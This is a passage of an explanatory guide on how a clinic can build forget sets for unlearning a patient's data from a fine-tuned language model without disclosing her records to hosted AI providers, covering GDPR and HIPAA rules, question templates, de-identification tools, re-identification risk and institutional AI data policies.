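| "Carol Dunmore has acute intermittent porphyria." | Yes | Yes |
| "Patient 7, a 58-year-old woman, was admitted on 3 March 2025 with acute intermittent porphyria. Her sister has it too." | Yes | Quite possibly, since the details could single her out |
| "Patient 7 has acute intermittent porphyria." | Yes | Probably not, unless other prompts add details |
| "Acute intermittent porphyria affects haem production." | No | No |

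Removing HIPAA's 18 identifiers therefore doesn't guarantee that a note falls outside the GDPR. The clinic also has to assess all its prompts about Patient 7 together.

Even if the provider can't identify Dunmore, the clinic still needs a legal basis and a health-data exception for its own use of her data, and it must tell her about recipients. The judgment makes it less certain whether the provider still counts as a processor, so the clinic should sign an Article 28 contract anyway. The law firm Garrigues points out that a recipient of coded data may be unable to fulfil an erasure request because it can't tell which data belong to the person making it. Westmere should therefore keep the key until the provider has deleted every prompt about Patient 7.

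Regulators are still adapting their guidance. The EDPB's draft guidelines of January 2025 count more data as personal than the Court does. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025), the guidelines treat coded data as personal if anyone could use additional information to link the data to an individual.

A newer draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), was open for comment until 30 October 2026. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) describes the draft's approach as recipient-specific, meaning that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. It also warns that relatives' genetic information can help identify someone in a dataset even if the relatives never receive the dataset. Acute intermittent porphyria is hereditary, so the clinic should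 take particular care with genetic results and family history.

### The proposal to change the definition

The Commission's version of the Digital Omnibus would have added a broader exemption to the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no means it was reasonably likely to use to identify the person, even if a later recipient did. The proposal would also have let the Commission set technical criteria for when coded data stop being personal. These changes would have made it easier for a model provider to treat "Patient 7" prompts as outside the GDPR.

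The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in February 2026, objecting that it went beyond the Court's case law and would result in "significantly narrowing the concept of personal data" (Privacy Laws & Business, *EDPB and EDPS on EU Digital Omnibus*).

The negotiating position that EU member states agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition and instead proposes new provisions on pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary on an earlier draft, explains that a new Article 29a would require the EDPB to issue an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation within 12 months of the law's entry into force.

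The Council's June draft also differs from the Commission's text on what happens when a recipient passes on coded data. Under the draft, if the next recipient can identify the person, the data become personal for both recipients. A provider that couldn't identify Patient 7 would therefore have to consider whether its subcontractors could.

None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to agree its position in February 2027. Parliament must then negotiate with the Council. Unless and until the law changes, a clinic that sends coded prompts has to apply the current definition and the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*.

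## Sending less: placeholders, masked text and templates

The Westmere Clinic can use a hosted model to word the forget data and keep the facts about Carol Dunmore on its own computers. The model could write questions with blanks, work from a placeholder or invent other patients, or the clinic could send it a note with the identifying details masked. Masking is the riskiest of these options because the prompt still starts from her record.

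### Questions with blanks

An engineer can ask a hosted model to write 30 versions of a question about a patient's diagnosis, using placeholders for the patient's details. A short program at the clinic then fills them in from Dunmore's record.

| Template from the hosted model | Entry after the clinic fills it in |
|---|---|
| "What did [DOCTOR] diagnose in [PATIENT]?" Answer: "[DIAGNOSIS]" | "What did Dr Stubbs diagnose in Carol Dunmore?" Answer: "Acute intermittent porphyria" |
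| "Which patient did [DOCTOR] treat for [DIAGNOSIS] in [MONTH]?" Answer: "[PATIENT]" | "Which patient did Dr Stubbs treat for acute intermittent porphyria in March 2025?" Answer: "Carol Dunmore" |
| "In [MONTH], [PATIENT] received ___ for [DIAGNOSIS]." Answer: "[TREATMENT]" | "In March 2025, Carol Dunmore received ___ for acute intermittent porphyria." Answer: "Hemin" |

Xu and colleagues used GPT-5 in a similar way, only to write BiForget's prompt templates.

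The provider learns nothing about any patient from such a request. The clinic can also collect the templates before anyone asks for deletion and reuse them for every later deletion request, so the provider never receives a list of patients who want their data removed.

The templates have to vary because, as Yoon and colleagues found, a model trained on one stock phrase may learn to suppress only that phrase. Thirty wordings for each of ten kinds of fact would give 300 questions per patient. The program should skip a template when the record has no value for it. A question about an operation Dunmore never had would add an unfamiliar fact to the forget set, and Kim and colleagues found that such facts damage the model's other knowledge.

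Unusual facts are harder to cover with templates. Suppose the note records that Dunmore's sister recognised the disease from her own symptoms. No general template is likely to fit this fact, and asking the hosted model for a special one would reveal the fact. A local model can write the few questions that such facts need.

### Prompts built around a name

Geometric Unlearning (Tan and colleagues, May 2026) needs no facts about the person beyond a name. GPT-5 receives the name and writes eight kinds of prompt: a biography, a factual question, a task, a comparison, a dialogue, a summary, a paraphrase and an indirect reference. Everything else in the prompts must be fictional or unverifiable, and the answer is always something like "Not sure." One prompt about Dunmore might be "Write a two-sentence biography of Carol Dunmore, an archivist on the invented island of Larkhill."

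Such prompts can't tell the target model which facts to lose. The method instead changes the model's internal activations when it processes the name. The program first runs the model on a small set of prompts that it answers with a refusal or an expression of uncertainty. It calculates the mean of the activations, $\mu$, and the few directions in which they vary most. It then runs the fictional prompts and averages the activations around the name, which gives $z$. With $d=z-\mu$, and $d_{\text{out}}$ for the part of $d$ that lies outside those directions, the two forget losses for one prompt are

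$$L_{\text{cent}}=\lVert d\rVert^2,\qquad L_{\text{fold}}=\frac{2\,\lVert d_{\text{out}}\rVert^2}{\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

$L_{\text{cent}}$ pulls the activations towards the mean, and $L_{\text{fold}}$ penalises the share of the difference that lies outside the chosen directions. If $\lVert d\rVert^2$ is 10 and $\lVert d_{\text{out}}\rVert^2$ is 4, the losses are 10 and 0.8. As both fall, the model's activations at Dunmore's name become more like those for a question it can't answer. Two other losses keep the model's behaviour close to the original on the surrounding words and on prompts about other people.

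The table shows results for 20 TOFU authors and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Overlap measures how closely the model's answers match the true ones after unlearning, so lower is better. Utility was 0.598 before unlearning.

| Method | Overlap: original forget data | Overlap: name-only prompts | Utility: original forget data | Utility: name-only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
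| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| RMU | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Geometric Unlearning | – | 0.06 | – | 0.58 |

The name-only prompts worked well only with the method designed for them. This is unsurprising for NPO, because the answers in these prompts are "Not sure", which contains no true fact to suppress. A clinic that gives GPT-5 only a name to avoid disclosing more therefore can't use whichever unlearning method it prefers.

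Geometric Unlearning also left more behind than the low overlap suggests. Given the beginning of a true answer, the model could on average complete the last 17% of it word for word, compared with 3% to 10% after the other methods that used the original data. On the larger Llama 2 model, gradient difference with the original data had lower overlap and higher utility than Geometric Unlearning. In the two-author test, which is closer to a single patient's request, forget quality was 0.17 on Llama 2 and 0.58 on the smaller model, both well above the usual threshold of 0.05. For 20 authors, it was close to zero on both models.

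### Replacing the name with a placeholder

The clinic could avoid disclosing even Dunmore's name by asking GPT-5 for prompts about "PERSON_A" and inserting her name locally. Tan and colleagues did not test this, but it should work about as well as sending the real name, because their instructions already forbid real-world claims about the person. The clinic might have to specify the pronoun and correct a few awkward sentences.

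With a placeholder in the prompts, the target model would still train on the correct name. Their experiment with wrong names doesn't directly test this, because the wrong name stayed in the training text. Overlap rose from 0.06 to 0.35 when they built the prompts around a misspelled name, and to 0.42 with an alias.

The prompt for the retain data needs more care because it asks GPT-5 to write about people whose names resemble the target's, for instance by sharing a first name, surname or initials. A list containing "Carol Whitfield" and "Peter Dunmore" would give away most of the name the placeholder was meant to hide. The clinic should request these prompts with blanks too, and choose the similar names on its own computers.

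The method acts on the words around the name, so it has little to act on when a question omits the patient's name, as in "Which patient did Dr Stubbs treat for porphyria?" Tan and colleagues acknowledge that indirect references may be a weakness. If the clinic used this method, it would need to test the model with reversed questions like this one, made from its filled-in templates.

### A retain set of invented patients

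A hosted model can also help protect the knowledge the clinic wants to keep. In *GUARD*, Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write substitutes for the retain sets of three benchmarks, using only the format and general topic of each. The model produced 4,000 questions about new fictitious authors, about 1.6 million tokens of news articles and 500,000 tokens of fantasy fiction. The API calls cost about $40 in total.

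GUARD uses the retain set to decide how strongly to unlearn each forget example. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for forget example $i$ and $\bar g_r$ the average gradient over the retain set. The method calculates

$$a_i=\bar g_r^{\top}g_i,\qquad \omega_i=n_f\,\frac{e^{-a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-a_j/\tau}}$$

where $n_f$ is the number of forget examples and $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. A large $a_i$ means that unlearning the example would also damage the retained knowledge, so the example gets a smaller weight $\omega_i$. Suppose the forget set has two questions, one about how hemin helped Dunmore ($a=0.03$) and one about her admission date ($a=0$). With $\tau=0.03$, the value in the experiments, their weights are 0.54 and 1.46. The model would unlearn the date more strongly than the medical knowledge that other patients need.

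When Niu and colleagues added these weights to NPO and unlearned 20 TOFU authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones for the remaining authors rose from 78.5% to 89.3% with the real retain set and to 86.1% with the synthetic one. Forgetting hardly changed. TOFU is an easy test for synthetic data because GPT-4 wrote the original data too. But the result is more convincing because the synthetic sets also provided roughly three quarters of the real sets' benefit on real news articles and Harry Potter material.

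However, the synthetic data only set the weights. NPO still trained on the real retain data, so the experiments don't show that invented patients can replace real ones at every step. Westmere can keep its real retain set on its own computers and use the synthetic notes only where they help.

Requests for notes about invented patients disclose nothing about Dunmore unless the engineers try to exclude her by name. Niu and colleagues prohibited any overlap with the names of the authors to be forgotten, and used GPT-4 to check for details from the forget set. For the clinic, an instruction such as "do not mention Carol Dunmore" would disclose what it wants to protect. The clinic can instead search the finished notes for her name locally. It should also ask for a range of diseases, so that the request doesn't single out porphyria.

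### Training on masked text

With masking, the clinic hides part of the real note before sending the rest. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (October 2025) found that replacing randomly chosen tokens in the forget data with asterisks barely changed unlearning until more than about 30% of the tokens were masked.

Training with RMU on the complete text lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 63.9% to 32.3%. Training on text with 30% masked lowered it to 33.8%. General knowledge scores were 56.9% with the complete text and 56.3% with the masked text. NPO removed almost all the tested knowledge of the Harry Potter books in both cases, and scores on the retained material were 57.2 with the complete text and 55.3 with the masked text.

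These results don't apply to a note with its identifiers removed. A de-identification tool is meant to hide every mention of a name, whereas random masking leaves most of the important words visible and rarely hides every mention of the same one. If Dunmore's name appears five times in a note, masking each mention with a probability of 30% hides all five only about once in 400 attempts.

The study's own explanation supports this. A language model picked out the words most relevant to biosecurity, and training on those words alone worked about as well as training on the full text. In one printed example, random masking left 89% of these words in place. For a deletion request, Dunmore's name is one of the most important words. Training on "[PATIENT] has acute intermittent porphyria" does not train the model to forget this about her in particular, and may weaken what it has learned about the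 disease.

The clinic should therefore mask Dunmore's details only in the prompt and restore them before training. If it masks the clinical facts as well as the identifiers, the prompt is in effect a template.

### How many identifiers the tools miss

The protection depends on finding the identifiers. In November 2026, *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) tested a toolkit that runs on a workstation with a 16 GB graphics card. The toolkit combines fixed rules for identifiers such as phone numbers, a small model trained on clinical notes, and Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter open-weight language model. It masks anything any of the three detects, and returns nothing if one of them fails.

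It missed 10 of 889 identifiers in a collection of nursing notes. It found 95.3% of the identifiers in hospital discharge summaries, which left about 1,360 in 494 summaries, or nearly three in each. Almost all the misses were invented names that Burkin's program had inserted where the original text had a blank and didn't make clear whose name belonged there, so real names might be easier to detect.

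Local shorthand causes other errors. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on 100 notes from children with cancer at Texas Children's Hospital. Two purpose-built tools, Stanford TiDE and OpenMed PII, each missed at least a fifth of the identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 4%, or about two per note, including building names and abbreviations such as "TCH" for the hospital. When the researchers listed such categories in the prompt, Claude found 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had missed. They used Claude under a business associate agreement (BAA), which the clinic would need too.

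A hosted model can help build a local tool without seeing real patients' notes. In *Large Language Model Empowered Privacy-Protected Framework for PHI Annotation in Clinical Notes*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues used language models to write synthetic notes with made-up identifiers, then trained a local Llama 3 model on them. On 100 real notes from Emory's hospitals, the trained model was more precise than before but found only 54% of the identifiers, down from 59%.

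| Notes | Tool | Local or hosted | Identifiers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing notes | Burkin's toolkit | Local | 98.9% |
| Nursing notes | Stanford/Penn de-identifier | Local | 96.1% |
| Discharge summaries | Burkin's toolkit | Local | 95.3% |
| Discharge summaries | Stanford/Penn de-identifier | Local | 73.8% |
| Children's cancer notes | OpenMed PII | Local | 80.1% |
| Children's cancer notes | Stanford TiDE | Local | 75.9% |
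| Children's cancer notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hosted | 96.0% |
| Emory notes | Llama 3 8B after training | Local | 54% |
| Emory notes | GPT-4 | Hosted | 69% |

The studies used different notes and counting rules, so their figures are not directly comparable. But the Stanford/Penn result changed from one collection to the other, which is a good reason to test any tool on the clinic's own notes. The people who label the test data also miss identifiers. In the Texas notes, the language models flagged 414 apparent identifiers that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these, and all were real.

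Westmere has an advantage over a hospital cleaning thousands of notes for release. It already has Dunmore's name, birth date, address and record number, so it can search for each of them directly. Burkin's toolkit can also search for known patient details, but this feature was not tested because the test data had no matching patient records. TiDE has a similar feature, which Palacios and colleagues turned off to make their main comparison fair. A person can also read one masked note in a few minutes before the clinic sends it.

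Removing too much matters less here than in most uses of these tools, because Westmere can restore the missing words in the finished questions. With Burkin's most thorough settings, only about 54% of the passages that the toolkit masked in the nursing notes contained an identifier, which would spoil a dataset for researchers. Westmere should still choose the thorough settings. It should avoid asking the language model to double-check its own findings, because that step discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers in one of Burkin's tests.

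### Identifying Dunmore from what remains

Removing every name and number would still leave the description of the illness. Palacios and colleagues explain that a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a patient. They cite a study of Washington State discharge records that listed the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no names or addresses. Its researchers used news reports to uniquely match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

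The same could happen to Dunmore. Suppose ten people in the clinic's region have acute intermittent porphyria, and a patient group's website names all of them. A prompt that mentions only the diagnosis could refer to any of the ten. If each goes into hospital about once a year, the chance that one of the other nine was admitted on 3 March 2025 is about 9 in 365, or 2.5%. If the prompt also includes that date, a public post in which Dunmore mentioned going into hospital that day would almost certainly identify her. Changing the date to "2025" prevents this match, although her age and sex would still rule out some of the other nine.

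Masking the clinic's name and the diagnosis would not hide much either, because the provider would still see the clinic's account and any mention of hemin.

Language models can automate this kind of inference. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) studies models that try to recover masked details in Wikipedia text, European court rulings and synthetic clinical notes. The clinical notes describe no real patients, so we can't tell from them how often a model would identify someone like Dunmore. That rate would also depend heavily on what else an attacker could find out about her. The paper recommends running such models before releasing a text, to find details that make re-identification easier. Westmere could do this with a local model and remove any clue that lets the model guess a masked detail.

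### Differentially private notes

Another way to avoid sending real notes is to train a local model on them and have it write synthetic ones. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of notes that differ by one note. A training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible results $S$,

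$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. With $\varepsilon=1$, if a result has a 1% chance when a particular note is left out of training, its chance when the note is included is at most about 2.7%, plus $\delta$. The developer enforces this limit during training by capping each note's effect on the model's parameters and adding random noise.

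This does not guarantee that names stay out of the synthetic notes. In *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 1,304 clinical notes and generated a synthetic version of each note. With differential privacy at $\varepsilon=1$, the notes from Llama 3.1 8B still leaked identifiers from 27 of the originals, compared with 29 without it. For GPT-2, the number fell further, from 49 to 15.

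The differential privacy guarantee applies to one note at a time, so it is much weaker for a name that appears in many notes. The prompts also contained key phrases from the real notes. Sarkar and colleagues removed the listed identifiers from these phrases, but the differentially private training did not protect the remaining clinical details.

The effect of differential privacy on quality depended on the model. GPT-2 included 24% of the requested key phrases without differential privacy but only 5% with $\varepsilon=1$. Llama 3.1 showed no such drop, including 19% without it and 22% with it. Training a Llama model took about 90 minutes on one data-centre GPU, and generating each set of notes took about seven hours.

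Differentially private notes are unsuitable as Dunmore's forget set, because the forget set has to contain her particular facts and the method is designed to limit the influence of her record. They could serve as retain data or as sample notes for a hosted model to turn into templates. For either use, the clinic should leave Dunmore's notes out of the training data and check the synthetic notes for other patients' identifiers before sending any.

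## Matching the generator to the sensitivity of the data

For Carol Dunmore's request, the Westmere Clinic can use a hosted model to write question templates and a local model to handle the facts in her note. It should therefore answer six questions separately for each kind of prompt.

### Six questions in order

1. Does the seed contain anything about a real person, or any other confidential matter? If not, the clinic can use a hosted model.
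2. Could a topic, template or placeholder replace the seed? If so, the clinic should send that instead.
3. Does a law, a contract or a promise to the patient bar the recipient? If so, the seed has to stay inside the clinic.
4. Do the provider's terms cover this exact service? If not, the clinic needs better terms or a local model.
5. Is a local generator good enough? If so, the clinic should use it.
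6. What harm would follow if someone exposed the prompt? If the harm would be serious, the clinic should accept a weaker local forget set or find another remedy.

Engineers can answer the first two questions without a lawyer, and many prompts need only those two. "Anything about a real person" includes what the clinic's account reveals about that person, so Dunmore's name counts even without a diagnosis. Information can also be confidential without concerning a person. For example, a software company that wants its model to forget an unpatched security flaw would disclose the flaw by describing it in a prompt.

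The third question comes before the fourth because a provider can't release the clinic from a promise to someone else. If Westmere has promised patients in its privacy notice that it never shares their records with AI companies, that promise still applies after it signs a business associate agreement (BAA) with one. The fourth question applies to the specific account, model and feature used on the day of the call, since a BAA that covers ordinary requests may exclude batch jobs.

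Before it tests generators on invented patients, the clinic should decide how large an advantage would justify a disclosure. Suppose its model has learned 40 facts about an invented patient. If the model still reveals three of them after training on the local forget set and two after training on the hosted one, another run could reverse the result. If it reveals 20 after the local set and two after the hosted one, the hosted set is clearly better. Xu and colleagues averaged five runs with different random seeds, and the clinic should also repeat its test. It should try a better prompt or a larger local model before concluding that it needs a hosted one.

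On the last question, many institutions already rank data by potential harm. The research computing group at the University of California, Riverside (UCR) lists identifiable health information at the university's highest level, for data whose disclosure could cause severe harm. But the clinic needs more than one level for health information. Disclosing Dunmore's porphyria might distress her or complicate a life insurance application, while disclosing another patient's injuries and new address could help a violent partner find her. Low potential harm does not override a legal bar or missing terms.

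### How institutions classify data for AI tools

Large institutions usually answer the third and fourth questions in advance, with a list of approved tools for each class of data. Stanford University's *Approved AI Services* sorts data into low, moderate and high risk, with a separate category for high-risk data that includes protected health information (PHI). Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *AI and Generative Technology Use at CUIMC* has a similar table. The Indian Health Service, which provides federal healthcare to American Indians and Alaska Natives, explains its rules for staff in *AI Tools for HHS* (2026).

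| Institution | Hosted service | Most sensitive data allowed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | Chat models in its AI Playground | High-risk data without PHI | A Stanford login |
| Stanford University | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other models through its AI API Gateway | PHI | Access through the gateway |
| Stanford University | Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Google Vertex | PHI | A university cloud account, regular security checks and a risk assessment |
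| Columbia University Irving Medical Center | ChatGPT Education API | PHI | Ethics-board approval if the use is research |
| Columbia University Irving Medical Center | Claude API for Education | Confidential data without PHI | A Columbia account |
| Indian Health Service | The health department's ChatGPT and Gemini | Sensitive data without PHI or other personal identifiers | Access only through the department's links |

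Stanford University tells staff not to enter moderate- or high-risk data into outside AI tools unless a Stanford business associate agreement (BAA) covers the tool.

Approval depends on more than the model. Stanford allows PHI in Claude through its gateway but not through its Playground, and Columbia's medical center does not allow it in Claude's education API at all. Strong security is not enough either. The federal versions of ChatGPT and Gemini have the government's highest security authorisation for cloud services, yet staff are not allowed to enter patient records. One possible reason is that HHS's ChatGPT stores prompts for 30 days and will train the model on users' inputs, according to the department's privacy assessment (HHS, 2025).

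These institutions also don't automatically trust local models. Stanford allows PHI on its Carina computing cluster, but only low- and moderate-risk data on two others, Sherlock and Marlowe. A Stanford researcher could therefore send a patient's note to an approved hosted model but not process it with an open-weight model on Sherlock. Columbia's medical center requires a formal risk assessment before anyone deploys a locally installed model.

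An approved product can have unapproved features. Stanford University's *Responsible AI for everyone* describes this as classifying by feature rather than by product. It limits Microsoft's free Copilot Chat to low- and moderate-risk data, but Stanford's list of approved services permits protected health information in the same tool. When rules conflict like this, an engineer should follow the stricter one until the university answers in writing.

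None of these lists has a category for forget data. The simplest rule is to give a forget set the same classification as the record it came from. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* reports that the Australian Department of Finance already uses the classification of the data, not the task, to determine which tool its staff may use. Before staff use personal information with the approved version of Copilot, they must complete a privacy assessment and confirm that the people concerned have been told the department may use AI.

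### Topics and published facts

Removing hazardous knowledge is the easiest of the six cases. If the seed is only a topic such as "biosecurity", it contains nothing confidential, so a hosted model is acceptable. The textbook method of Zhu and colleagues needs only a topic as input. The developer still has to check that the provider's usage rules allow the request, and to store the output securely if it is dangerous.

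However, a hosted model is not always the best choice. Using OBLIVIATE, Xu and colleagues reduced Llama 3's accuracy on biosecurity questions from 71% to 59% with the textbook set and to 24% with text Llama 3 had written itself. On cybersecurity, the results were almost the same, at 28% and 27%. A hosted model would also be unacceptable if the seed named an unpublished weakness in a laboratory's defences, because the prompt would disclose it to the provider.

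A public figure's published medical history is also an acceptable seed for most developers. The person's name is often enough, as it was for Steve Jobs's illness in SUITE. But published health information can still be personal data in Europe. The GDPR has an exception for health data that people have manifestly made public themselves, which would cover an illness described in the person's own memoir. If a newspaper revealed the illness against the person's wishes, the developer needs another exception before using any generator.

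The answer is different for a hospital that treated the celebrity, because a prompt from its account could confirm that she was a patient there, even if every fact in the prompt had appeared in the press. Any developer should also avoid mentioning a deletion request, which may be private. The developer can ask for questions about the published biography without explaining why it wants them.

Published case reports are suitable for hosted models when researchers use them as published. *AMNESIA* drew its notes from a public collection and promises to release its own data without a data use agreement, so no duty of confidentiality prevented the use of a hosted model. Northwestern University's *Data Security with AI Tools* likewise allows public data in publicly available AI tools. Researchers should still check each article's licence, because some restrict commercial use.

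Westmere has less freedom with a published report about its own patient. If Dr Stubbs's article described Dunmore anonymously, a prompt linking the article to her name would disclose more than the journal did. The clinic can use the article for a general test of its pipeline, but it should treat the questions for her deletion request as patient data.

### Access-controlled research notes

Notes from a restricted collection such as MIMIC should go to a local model, even though they are de-identified, because researchers promise PhysioNet not to share access with anyone. PhysioNet sets conditions for cloud services, but it says it can't verify what those services do with data and doesn't endorse any of them. A team that needs a hosted model should therefore ask for written permission.

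The US National Institutes of Health is clearer about the genetic data it controls. According to NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, putting such data into public AI tools through prompts violates the terms of access. Those terms also forbid sharing "Data Derivatives" with anyone outside the approved request without written approval. Questions written from a restricted record would probably count as derivatives. If so, a researcher who generated them locally would need that approval before sending them to a hosted judge.

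The target model may also be a problem, because NIH warns that sharing or retaining a generative model trained on controlled-access data can violate the same terms. A researcher who hopes to solve this by unlearning the data should ask NIH first, since traces of it may remain in the model.

Researchers can still use a hosted model to write blank templates or invented notes, as long as they do not paste a restricted note into the prompt as an example of the format.

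### Identifiable notes with a BAA and zero retention

HIPAA probably allows the clinic to send the necessary facts from Dunmore's note to a hosted generator under a BAA, and the GDPR may allow it under a processor contract. People disagree about whether the clinic should use a hosted one when a local model could do the work.

The case for the hosted model is that healthcare already depends on outside companies that patients don't individually approve. Digital Health's *NHSE to roll out Microsoft AI assistant to 505,000 NHS staff* reports plans to use Copilot for tasks such as helping clinicians draft letters. According to NHS England's guidance for health organisations, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the legal basis for using the tool is typically the one that already applies to the task. NHS England takes a similar approach to ambient scribes, which listen to consultations and draft notes. It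 does not require patients' explicit consent to use the scribes in individual care but considers transparency essential, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

Keeping the work local also has risks. A small clinic may patch its computers less reliably than a large provider does, and its staff may get around a strict ban. The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* warns that restrictive policies lead to significant use of AI outside the organisation's oversight. If a clinic forbids every hosted model and offers no alternative, an engineer may paste the note into a personal account.

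The case against is that a contract makes a disclosure lawful but does not make it necessary. Each additional recipient creates another place where Dunmore's data could leak or a court could order their preservation. Some institutions have rules that reflect this concern:

- St. Edward's University's *AI & Data Safety* requires a local AI tool isolated from the internet for highly confidential data, including data from research on people.
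- Penn State's *Data Protection* bars the university's two most sensitive levels of data from every AI tool, including those the university provides.
- SMU's *Using AI Tools with University Data* allows approved tools but tells staff to use the minimum data and de-identify it when practical.

The NHS examples are also weaker precedents than they first appear because, unlike a forget set, a letter or consultation note contributes to the patient's care. NHS England advises that Copilot should not access patient record systems, which is where Dunmore's note would be. And most patients whose letters Copilot drafts have not asked the hospital to erase their data.

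The objection to avoidable disclosure is more persuasive for deletion requests. Kim and colleagues' method took only about four minutes per person on a local machine, so avoiding the disclosure need not take much computing time. The clinic should use a local generator by default, provided that the results are about as good and the computer is at least as secure as the clinic's other systems for patient records.

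If the local forget set fails badly, the clinic has to weigh a hosted call, which discloses Dunmore's facts to one provider under contract, against keeping a model that has not forgotten them and may reveal them to everyone who can use it. If only her own doctors use the model, incomplete forgetting adds little risk because they can already read her record, so the hosted call is hard to justify. If the clinic offers the model to patients or other hospitals, the call may reduce her overall exposure.

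In that situation, the hosted call is a reasonable exception. The clinic should send a short list of facts with a code in place of Dunmore's name, not the note. It should also tell her beforehand and let her object. If she objects, the clinic can repeat the fine-tuning without her notes or withdraw the model.

### Identifiable notes without a BAA

Without a BAA, the clinic must not send the same notes, even if the provider promises zero retention and the hosted model would write much better questions. Other healthcare organisations are similarly strict. ELFT (2026), an NHS trust in East London, bars patient data from generative AI unless its Digital Solutions Board has approved the use. In *Copilot Chat launches*, University Hospitals of Liverpool Group tells staff that entering patient information into the tool would be a data breach, which they would have to record in the hospitals' incident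 system.

The clinic can sign a BAA and go through the questions again, or fully de-identify the text on its own computers first. If the clinic needs only varied wording, blank templates are quicker than either. If an engineer has already sent the note, the clinic should stop the job, ask the provider to delete any copies and assess whether it has to notify Dunmore. Signing a BAA afterwards would not make the earlier disclosure lawful.

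### A clinic with no hardware

A clinic with no GPUs probably runs its target model on someone else's machines. If it rents a cloud server, it already needs a BAA with the cloud company, and it can run an open-weight generator on the same server without sending the data to another company. If a software vendor runs the model, the vendor should do the unlearning as well. The clinic should ask in writing which generator and judge the vendor uses and whether either one sends prompts to another company.

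Writing the questions takes much less computing power than training. *AMNESIA* trained its target model on eight AMD MI250X data-centre processors, but an ordinary laptop can fill in templates that a hosted model wrote in advance. It may also be able to run a language model that rewords the few facts that don't fit a template. At four bits per parameter, the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model take up about 3.5 GB, so they fit in the memory of many office computers. The model would run slowly, and compressing it this much can make its writing worse, so someone should check each question against the note.

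A clinic that can't manage even this could send a few coded facts to a hosted model under a BAA, but it should first consider whether it needs the fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model only helps with routine letters, the clinic could delete it and return to the original version, which was never trained on Dunmore's notes. The clinic would then need no forget set and would disclose nothing to a generator.
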